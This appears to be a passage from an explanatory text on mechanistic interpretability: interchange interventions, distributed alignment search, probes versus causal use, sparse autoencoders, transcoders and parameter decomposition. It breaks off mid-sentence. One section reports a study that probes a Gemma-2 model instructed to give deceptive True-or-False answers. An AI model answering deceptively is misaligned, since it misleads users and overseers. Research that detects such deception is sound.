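For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues take (△, △, △, □) as the base and (□, △, △, △) as the source. The swap concerns only the first pair:

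| Run | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base: △ △ △ □ | yes | no | false |
| source: □ △ △ △ | no | yes | false |
| base with the helper from the source | no | no | **true** |

Both pairs now count as unequal, so they match and the output should change to true. This is a demanding test because neither original run outputs true. The output would stay false if V had no effect on the answer. It would also be false if V held the answers for both pairs, because copying V would then reproduce the source's output.

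Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that the first four neurons of its first hidden layer (a neuron is a single number in a layer) correspond to the helper. The next four correspond to the same question about the second pair. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each helper, plus another 531,441 when both helpers come from separate sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's in every case.

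When the two match under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that it describes the network correctly at a simpler level, including how the network behaves when someone interferes with it. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } i = \text{algorithm's output after swap } i\big].$$

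If each base input were its own source, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. On a balanced hierarchical equality task, the baseline to beat is about 50%. A swap that never affects the network gets this score because the algorithm's output also stays the same half of the time. The test for a carry in Llama-3.1 was also an interchange intervention, and its best score of 65% is an IIA.

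Researchers running these tests originally assumed that each helper has its own group of neurons, separate from those of every other variable. They had to search through possible groups one by one.

### Finding a helper spread over many neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network with just two hidden neurons to show how that assumption can fail. The inputs are two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the target is whether both are 1. The network rotates the input by 20 degrees,

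$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This is right for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds the first bit, and tests this with 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. The swap should change the first bit to 1 and the answer to "yes". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "no". The network does contain the first bit, but each neuron mixes it with the second. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers "yes".

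Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right rotation automatically. For a single helper, the swapped activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big] = h_{\text{base}} + R^{-1}PR\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

R is the rotation. P keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the reverse. So the first k rotated coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base. The second form shows that the swap moves the base activation along only k directions, though each direction can involve every neuron in the layer.

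To learn R, researchers compute the algorithm's predicted output for many combinations of base and source. They then adjust R step by step to bring the network's output after the swap closer to that prediction, leaving the network's weights unchanged. DAS differs from probing in that researchers fit R to control the network's output, whereas they fit a probe to predict the helper's value. They still have to choose the layer and the number of directions, k.

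Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a trained three-layer network that solves hierarchical equality perfectly. Each layer has 16 neurons, and each variable in the algorithm gets eight directions. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equalities, another computes only the first equality, and the last stores only the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

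| Variables in the algorithm | Best group of neurons, layer 1 | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 60% | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| first equality only | 64% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| identity of the first object | 50% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

A search restricted to groups of neurons would have suggested that the network hardly represents the helper. With rotation, just one direction for each equality gives an IIA of 88%. Geiger and colleagues computed the scores on the same data they used to learn the rotations. This would normally be a concern, but a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable quantities, and they used 640,000 training examples. The search with rotation took 502 seconds, while they estimate that trying every possible group of neurons would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years.

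Even a perfect IIA leaves some doubt about what the swapped value represents. A network might store the first two objects side by side in those eight directions, and swapping both objects would have the same effect as swapping "equal" for "unequal". To check this, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the directions they had found for the first equality and tried to swap only the identity of the first object. The IIA was 51%, so the network seems to store whether the objects are equal rather than the objects themselves.

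The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model, after it was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the suspected helper was whether the first word implies the second. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for this helper in layer 9. But the second rotation could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%, so the part of the layer that seemed to represent the relation between the two words mostly represented the words themselves.

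They also ran DAS on untrained networks, as a control like the one used for probes. In small networks, the IIA stayed at chance. It rose only when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, which gave DAS many more random mechanisms to search.

### Changes to the search since 2023

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the method to the language model Alpaca and introduces Boundless DAS, which removes the need to guess k, the number of directions, or search for it separately. Boundless DAS learns a number between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate that sets how much of that coordinate comes from the source.

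A swap may also leave the network in an unrealistic state, because the swapped activation combines two runs in a way the network may never produce on its own. In the two-neuron example, swapping h₁ alone gave 0.60 and 0.94, which no input produces, while the correctly rotated swap gave exactly the activations for 1, 1. An output from an impossible state is weaker evidence about how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem and describes a more general form of DAS, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation. An extra set of coordinates is reserved for activity that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

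The choice of transformation reflects an assumption about how the network being studied encodes helpers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) compares three options. Searching without a transformation is based on the assumption that helpers occupy separate neurons. Searching with a rotation is based on the assumption that they lie along directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If an invertible neural network replaces the rotation, the search can also find values that the network being studied encodes non-linearly.

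When Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, rotations again worked much better in the early layers than in the third. With the non-linear maps, the IIA for the equalities was close to perfect in all three layers. The low scores in the third layer therefore mean only that a rotation can no longer isolate the helper, which may still be there. However, the extra flexibility makes a high IIA weaker evidence of a helper, because the most complex maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network.

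## If a value can be read from a network, does the network use it?

A value is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations. It is causally used if changing it inside the network changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Several studies from 2026 test for both in the same network and often find decodable values in places where the network doesn't use them.

### A readable quotient

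Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task whose usual solution suggests exactly which helpers to look for. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 123 in base 7 is 234, because 123 = 2 × 49 + 3 × 7 + 4. To find the digit at position 1, divide 123 by 7¹ to get 17.57, round down to 17, and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 3. For a number N, base B and position D, the candidate helpers are the power B^D, the quotient N/B^D and the rounded-down quotient, each of which would be an exact intermediate.

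Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on this task, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B absent from the training data. The researchers then used linear probes to look for the helpers. They scored each probe by R², the share of a value's variation that the probe predicts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

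| Value | Probe on N, B and D themselves | Best probe on the trained networks | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 0.25 | 1.00 | D's position, layer 0 |
| N/B^D | 0.50 | 0.96 | D's position, layer 2 |
| rounded N/B^D | 0.50 | 0.96 | D's position, layer 2 |
| the answer | 0.33 | 0.94 | output position, layer 9 |

The values also peak in the order in which the formula uses them. This suggests that the networks follow the formula, but does not prove it.

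Probes could also read the helpers from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training, which weakens that conclusion. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

Patching gave much stronger evidence. D comes last in these prompts, so its position can hold information about all three inputs. Darade and Thorat ran the model on a second input, the donor. In every layer, they replaced only what attention carries from D's position to the output positions, using the values from the donor run. Suppose the original question is about a digit of 123 in base 7, and the donor question is about the same digit of 200. The donor's rounded-down quotient is 28, which gives a digit of 0. If the output positions read the quotient from D's position, the answer should change from 3 to 0.

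| The donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions take D from this place and ignore the quotient, although a probe can read the quotient there almost perfectly.

Darade and Thorat also blocked the same attention in subsets of the layers. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. Most of the information therefore reaches the output positions in early layers. This result alone would not have shown what that information is, because the quotients can already be decoded with high accuracy in early layers.

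The conclusion covers only the route from D's position to the output. A search for the most important connections suggests that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. How the output positions combine them is not yet known, and those positions might still compute a quotient.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output positions may also happen at D's position, where no later step uses the result. This could plausibly explain why a network would hold a quotient that it doesn't use.

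### Larger networks

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network of 27 million weights that solves Sudoku, mazes and other grid puzzles. The network keeps two internal states and refines them over many steps, updating the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level one.

From either state, linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probe's direction w (scaled to length 1) from the state z:

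$$z' = z - (w\cdot z)\,w.$$

Removing a direction found by the probe had about as little effect as removing a random one. But this evidence is weaker than in the base-digit study, because each state has 512 numbers and the network may hold the same information along several directions, so it may not need any single one. The result shows that the probe's directions aren't special, but the network may still use information about broken rules.

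The results for mazes are more informative because Rodrigues and Kang replaced a whole state. Probes could tell whether the network's path was valid about equally well from the high-level state (95.7%) and the low-level state (92.1%), but replacing the two states had different effects. From step 4 onwards, inserting the low-level state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while inserting the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

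They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features reduced accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features. The most active features are evidently not the ones that matter most, at least in this network.

In some cases a probe's direction affects the output, but the features most closely aligned with it mostly aren't the ones with the most influence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether a factual statement is true, in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's True-or-False answer for 18.1% of statements. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split this direction into features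 and ranked them twice, by how well they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

| Features removed (16 each) | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| aligned with the probe and strongly active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
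| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shift its reading three times as much as those high in both rankings, but change only half as many answers. The probe is still useful for choosing features if they are also selected by how active they are, so Tiwari and colleagues criticize only rankings that use the probe's weights alone.

It is less clear what the influential features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. This is partly because the model had originally answered True to 710 of the statements, but the removal still changed 12% of the True answers and only 4% of the False ones. The features seem mainly to push the answer towards True. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim to have found how the model produces deceptive answers in general.

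### Copied, mixed or computed?

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) argues that an ordinary probe's result is ambiguous whether or not the probe finds the value. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need replication, but Shalev Merin tests its methods unusually carefully.

A failed probe doesn't show that a value is absent. Shalev Merin made sets of ten word problems that were identical except for one digit of one number, so any difference between their activations at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. With each set's average subtracted, a probe could read the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three language models, and 92% to 97% in a fourth. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was only 12% to 27% accurate, where chance is 10%. Even with 45,000 training questions, it never exceeded 52%. The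 activations did contain the digit, but its effect on them was small compared with the differences between questions.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network computed the value. Every word or number that Shalev Merin varied could be read from the network's activations at the end of the prompt, including the color of some benches in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that appears to find a + b may therefore be reading a and b and adding them itself.

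The proposed protocol asks five questions about a suspected value:

1. Is it more than copies of the inputs? The probe has to beat the same kind of probe applied to perfect records of each input.
2. Does it follow the operation? If a problem changes from "gave her 5 more stickers" to "took 5 of her stickers", the sum should become less prominent in the activations and the difference more so.
3. Is it more than a generic mixture of the inputs? Shalev Merin generated artificial activations that mix the inputs without favoring the suspected value, and used them to set the passing score for the second question.
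4. Is it more prominent than other combinations of the inputs? This is only descriptive and doesn't count towards the verdict.
5. Does the network use it? This requires swapping the value between two problems, after excluding any directions that carry copies of the inputs.

The first question wouldn't help with a carry, because a linear probe can already read it perfectly from the units digits. Shalev Merin mostly looks for values such as (a + b) mod 5, which a linear probe can't compute reliably from separate records of a and b.

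For the second question, let s be the share of the variation in the activations that a value explains, once the effects of the copies have been subtracted. The score is

$$I = \tfrac12\Big[(s_{a+b} - s_{a-b})_{\text{plus problems}} + (s_{a-b} - s_{a+b})_{\text{minus problems}}\Big].$$

If a mixture always favors sums, its gain on the plus problems equals its loss on the minus problems. Passing requires I to be at least 30% of the average share for the value that each problem needs. The highest percentage among 420 sets of artificial activations was 19%.

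Shalev Merin applied this to Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers up to four times, using word problems with the answer a + b − c or a − b − c. On plus problems, the sum a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference a − b explained 0.4%. On minus problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. This gives an I of about 0.45%, or 63% of the average share for the needed value, which clearly passes the test. But the model might have found the answer some other way, and the needed value could still be readable because it equals the answer plus c. Swapping the value changed the answer in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, so whether Ouro uses it remains open.

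The protocol had mixed results on cases with known answers. An early version of the operation test missed a value that the model was about to write down, so Shalev Merin replaced it with the version above. In small transformers, the new version also gave a positive result at positions where the value was readable but unused. Passing the second question is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the fifth question tests whether the model uses it.

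### The same value, used in one place and idle in another

The protocol's clearest result comes from testing Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to get from the city to the country and then to the capital, but it never writes the country's name.

At the last token of a city's name, the model uses the country the city is in. Shalev Merin first replaced the whole state at that token with the state for a city in another country, and the answer changed to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. Swapping only the 24 directions that represent the country had the same effect in 79% of pairs, while swapping the directions that represent the city's name had none.

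The country was also readable at the last token of the prompt, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Swapping its directions there never changed the answer, and neither did replacing the whole state in any tested layer up to layer 20. A researcher who looked only at the end of the prompt, as many probing studies do, would have found the country but not the place where the network uses it.

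### Do models compute sub-answers before writing them?

Shalev Merin also used the protocol to retest a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that models compute sub-answers only while writing a chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before an answer. The problems look like "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a?", where the sub-answer is b = 5. According to Shalev Merin, the evidence for the claim came from patching and from a probe that could read the sub-answer in 51% of cases before the chain and 95% to 100% within it.

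A score of 51% before the chain is hard to interpret, because the probe might have missed a sub-answer that was there, or it might have been reading the 2 and the 3 rather than a sub-answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, several weaker tests do suggest an early sub-answer. Before the chain, the same kind of probe reads the sub-answer in 64% of cases. In a version with a shorter chain, swapping the directions for b also changed the b that the model later wrote, in 30% of pairs. But these directions partly overlapped with those for the copied digits, and once Shalev Merin excluded the overlap, the swap worked in only 2% of pairs. This result doesn't rule out an early sub-answer, and Shalev Merin concludes that the protocol can't determine whether there is one when the model writes a chain.

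The results are clearer when the model answers directly. Suppose two problems have the same answer, but one reaches it by 1 + 5 = 6 and the other by 3 + 3 = 6. If the model carries the sub-answer forward, replacing the first problem's 5 with the second's 3 should produce 1 + 3 = 4, which is the answer to neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state, in every layer, at all five positions between the end of the equation for b and the position that produces the answer. This produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differed between the two equations produced it in 88% to 90%. So the model doesn't seem to carry the sub-answer forward, and apparently goes back to the digits in the equation instead.

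A test on problems with the same answer can't show whether the model carries a finished answer forward, because swapping two identical answers changes nothing. In a further test on problems with different answers, replacing the same five positions produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer. That share is not negligible, but it is below the 10% threshold Shalev Merin had set.

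For direct answers, the retest supports Kudo and colleagues' view of the sub-answer, but it does not rule out a weak early version of the final answer. The retest covers only one of their nine models and single-digit problems that the model got right.

### Several algorithms can fit the same network

Interventions avoid many of the problems with probes, but several incompatible algorithms may pass the same intervention tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1.

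A network could compute XOR with different sets of helpers. It could check whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, or whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is. In a test of just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of assigning their helpers to neurons had a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

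XOR may be an especially bad case. It has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail. The candidate algorithms for the hierarchical equality task were much easier to tell apart.

Some of the duplicates are also harmless to a claim about a helper. If one layer computes a value and passes it to the next, swapping the value in either layer can have the predicted effect, and both locations are correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts these as conflicting explanations because they place the algorithm in different parts of the network. The conflict is more serious when the same activations fit two different helpers.

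Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. Under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm with the same outputs if they may use any invertible map to look for helpers. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some activation.

The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the helper's value, and select an activation that leads to the predicted output. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

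Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on a language task in which the model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that solves the task, even in language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm near-perfectly in small trained models that can't do the task.

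Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* describes how a search can combine a direction that differs between inputs but has no effect on the output with an unrelated direction that does affect it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is −2 for sentences about a man and 2 for sentences about a woman, and later layers don't use it. A second coordinate determines the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" then have the activations (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the network continues both with "is".

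Now take the man as the base and the woman as the source, and swap only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the activations is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2). The result is

$$(-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0,1),$$

so the verb changes to "are". A researcher might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although the model never does this.

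In this toy case, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the error. The false hypothesis predicts "are", but the model still continues with "is". False hypotheses that agree with the model's normal outputs are harder to detect. *Parasite Features* reports such false positives in trained language models for two-digit addition, found with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score in the search for a carry in Llama-3.1 would therefore have needed further checks.

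### How much does this matter?

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It may be good enough for practical purposes if it lets people predict and control the network's behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* presents this as reasonable, as long as researchers state what the explanation is for. This works well for someone who just wants to change an output, but being able to control the output isn't enough to show that the network computes a carry.

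Others want to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to prefer linear maps, which is that later parts of the system can probably read a linearly decodable value easily too. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption about the brain. The same consideration came up in choosing predictors for V-information.

However, linearity only approximates this. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations, although *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known non-linear example of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. They did find that simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect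 IIA later in training, so the complexity of the required map may be informative. But in the XOR networks, preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. If a map has memorized which activation belongs to which input, it should fail on inputs that the researchers left out of the search. Tiwari and colleagues chose their features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high in both rankings still changed more answers than those favored only by the probe (12.2% against 8.5%), but the gap was smaller. New inputs can't rule out every false match, because a map that has learned to compute the helper from the input will also work on them, and so may a parasite feature.

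Researchers can sometimes do without a map. Darade and Thorat replaced everything that one position sends to another, and controlled what this changed by choosing donors that differed in only one input. Shalev Merin's test of the five positions before the answer worked in a similar way. Neither test required an assumption about how the network encodes the suspected value. But replacing a whole state can't separate the value from everything else that differs between the two inputs, so researchers have to separate them through their choice of inputs.

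### Evidence for a claim of use

Suppose a researcher claims that a network uses a carry in two-digit addition. A probe provides little evidence for this claim, so the researcher has to swap the suspected representation of the carry between sums, preferably sums that weren't used to find it.

In the earlier test, which swapped the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, an answer of 32 would be good evidence because it isn't the answer to either sum. But the swapped activations might hold a copied digit instead of a carry. To check, the researcher can use 29 + 31 as the source, since its units digits also produce a carry. If the activations hold only the carry, the answer to 17 + 25 should stay at 42. If they hold the last digit of the second number, the network will combine 7 with 1 instead of 5, find no carry and produce a tens digit of 3.

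The claim should also specify the layer and position, since the network may use a value at one position and leave it unused at another. The researcher needs to run the usual controls, which are swaps along random directions and a repeat of the whole search on an untrained copy of the network.

A claim that the network does not use a value needs a positive control, meaning a comparable intervention that does change the output. In one of Shalev Merin's tests, excluding the copies and the answer left only 35% to 54% of the original directions for the sub-answer. Swapping what remained had almost no effect, but replacing the whole state just before the answer changed the output in 85% of pairs. The state at that position therefore affected the output, but the narrower swap may have been too weak to show whether the sub-answer affected it.

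## How can a helper be found when nobody has guessed what it is?

Training a probe requires the helper's correct value for every example, and an interchange intervention requires an algorithm that already contains the helper, so both methods depend on a good guess about what the helper is. The carry in addition is easy to guess because people carry when they add. But there is no textbook procedure for continuing a sentence, and even a network that adds may not use the textbook method. The alternative is to break the network into simple parts first and then work out what they represent.

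### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks up activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the vector h at one layer each time, and train a second network to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that this feature adds. In a common version, every column of W_d has length 1 and training minimizes

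$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures the error of the rewriting, and the second pushes most features to zero on each input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, up to a fixed number.

Researchers name the features afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate them. A feature that is active on 17 + 25 and 38 + 46 but not on 30 + 47 might represent a carry, which makes it a candidate for an intervention. Such features can affect the output, as they did in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments on deceptive answers.

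However, the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity at one layer, not any effect on the network's output. The network may therefore not use a feature at all, just as it may not use a value that a probe can read. Rewriting the activations also loses a lot of information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the rewritten activations replaced the real ones, the model predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training.

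A less obvious problem is feature splitting. Suppose that the activations of an adding network contain a carry direction plus small traces of the two units digits. A short list of features may have room for only one carry feature, while a longer list can have 45, one for each pair of digits that produces a carry. Only one feature is still active per sum, and the error is smaller because each feature also includes the traces of its two digits. This lowers the loss, but someone who reads through the list will find features for "7 and 5", "8 and 6" and so on, and no single feature for the carry.

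### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step of the network instead of rewriting a state. It receives the input of an MLP and has to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat m = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each feature activates when the input meets a certain condition, and then contributes to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs, so a single feature can represent a value that several layers pass along.

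With transcoders in place of the MLPs, researchers can link features into an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$\mathrm{attr}(s\to t) = a_s\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where a is a feature's activation and the derivative leaves out any effect that passes through other features. Researchers then remove the weak edges and follow the strong ones back from the output. If the model works out an unstated fact on the way, a feature for that fact may turn up in the middle, and in language models some have.

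An edge measures how strongly one feature influenced another on this prompt, but it doesn't give the rule that connects them. Suppose features x and y both have activation 1, and a third feature computes either their sum, x + y, or their product, x · y, which acts as an "and". Both edges into the third feature are 1 in either case, so they can't distinguish the sum from the product. A prompt where x is active and y isn't would separate the two, because the edge from x would still be 1 for the sum but 0 for the product. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the derivative understates the influence of a feature that acts through an attention head whose attention weights are already close to 0 or 1.

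Transcoders also split features. Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds on a small language model, with about 4,000 features and then with about 32,000. Nearly all the features were used at either size, and a geometric check suggested that the extra ones were fragments of existing features. This evidence comes from one small model and from researchers promoting a rival method, though they also report a result in the transcoders' favor. A language model was given five text samples, four of which activated the same feature, and had to pick out the other one. It did about as well with features from transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, as with the rival method.

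### Splitting up the weights

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it imitates, so it may compute the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting up the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long vector and look for component vectors with three properties: they add up to the original, the network needs only a few of them on any one input, and each is simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single component could hold all the weights involved, and removing it should then affect only inputs where the model uses this fact.

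Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's parameters into components and uses gradients to estimate how much each one matters on an input. It then runs the network with only the k most important components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. Braun and colleagues, who developed APD, tested it on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these computed more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and APD found a component for each function.

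APD is expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network. It also works only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers have to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both the large components and the need for k. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, or subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

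A subcomponent measures how far the activation points along v_c and adds that much of u_c to the output. For each input x, a trained function predicts an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number m_c between g_c and 1. One with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

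$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x\mid W'),\, f(x\mid W)\big) + \beta_2\sum_c g_c(x)^p, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top,$$

where D measures how far the altered network's output is from the original. The last term makes the method mark as few subcomponents as possible as important.

Random multipliers are a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result, so the stricter test counts both as important. The stricter test also works against feature splitting. Of the 45 separate carry features, 44 would count as unimportant on any given sum, but random multipliers would leave many of them partly on, and together they would distort the output.

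This version recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones. L3D, a related method described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), breaks up the gradients for individual inputs rather than breaking up the weights.

### A helper found in the weights of a language model

Random multipliers seldom produce the most damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD; Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for damaging combinations and trains against them. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages merging two unrelated functions into one subcomponent.

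They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. In separate runs, they raised the number of available subcomponents eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. So VPD doesn't seem to split features the way transcoders do.

After one prompt, "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. They needed six when the set only had to work with all the others turned off, but 150 when it also had to withstand damaging settings of the others.

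| Subcomponents in the set | Probability of "her", all others off | Probability of "her", others at damaging settings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | under 0.05% |
| 150 | 100% | 44% |

The six subcomponents form two routes. One carries something like "female" from "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model predicts the next word. The other responds to the verb and favors a pronoun. Removing the last subcomponent of the "female" route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", which is good evidence that the model uses this route.

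For "The prince lost", the corresponding route is less specific to gender. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt using only the six subcomponents found for the prince, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something in the text indicates a woman. If so, the helper is closer to a check for whether the person is female than to a check for which gender the person is. Someone designing a probe could easily miss this distinction.

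Another prompt ended inside an open angle bracket. Removing two subcomponents cut the probability of the matching closing bracket from 55% to 5%, and much of that probability moved to other closing symbols. The model apparently still detected that something was open but not which kind of bracket it was, so detecting an open symbol and identifying its type may be separate helpers.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The difference from the original output (the D in the loss) also grows sharply when the search for damaging combinations runs longer, from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale, but 67 million weights is still tiny for a language model.

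### From a network to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, set out to turn a whole network into readable code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks and has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights with changes that leave its outputs the same.
3. Group the states that the network passes through. If the groups match bits or whole numbers, replace the network with a table that lists the next state and output for every state and input.
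4. Find the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and write them as a Python program.

For adding two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, as two bits would. With x and y as the next two input bits, the program that MIPS wrote is equivalent to

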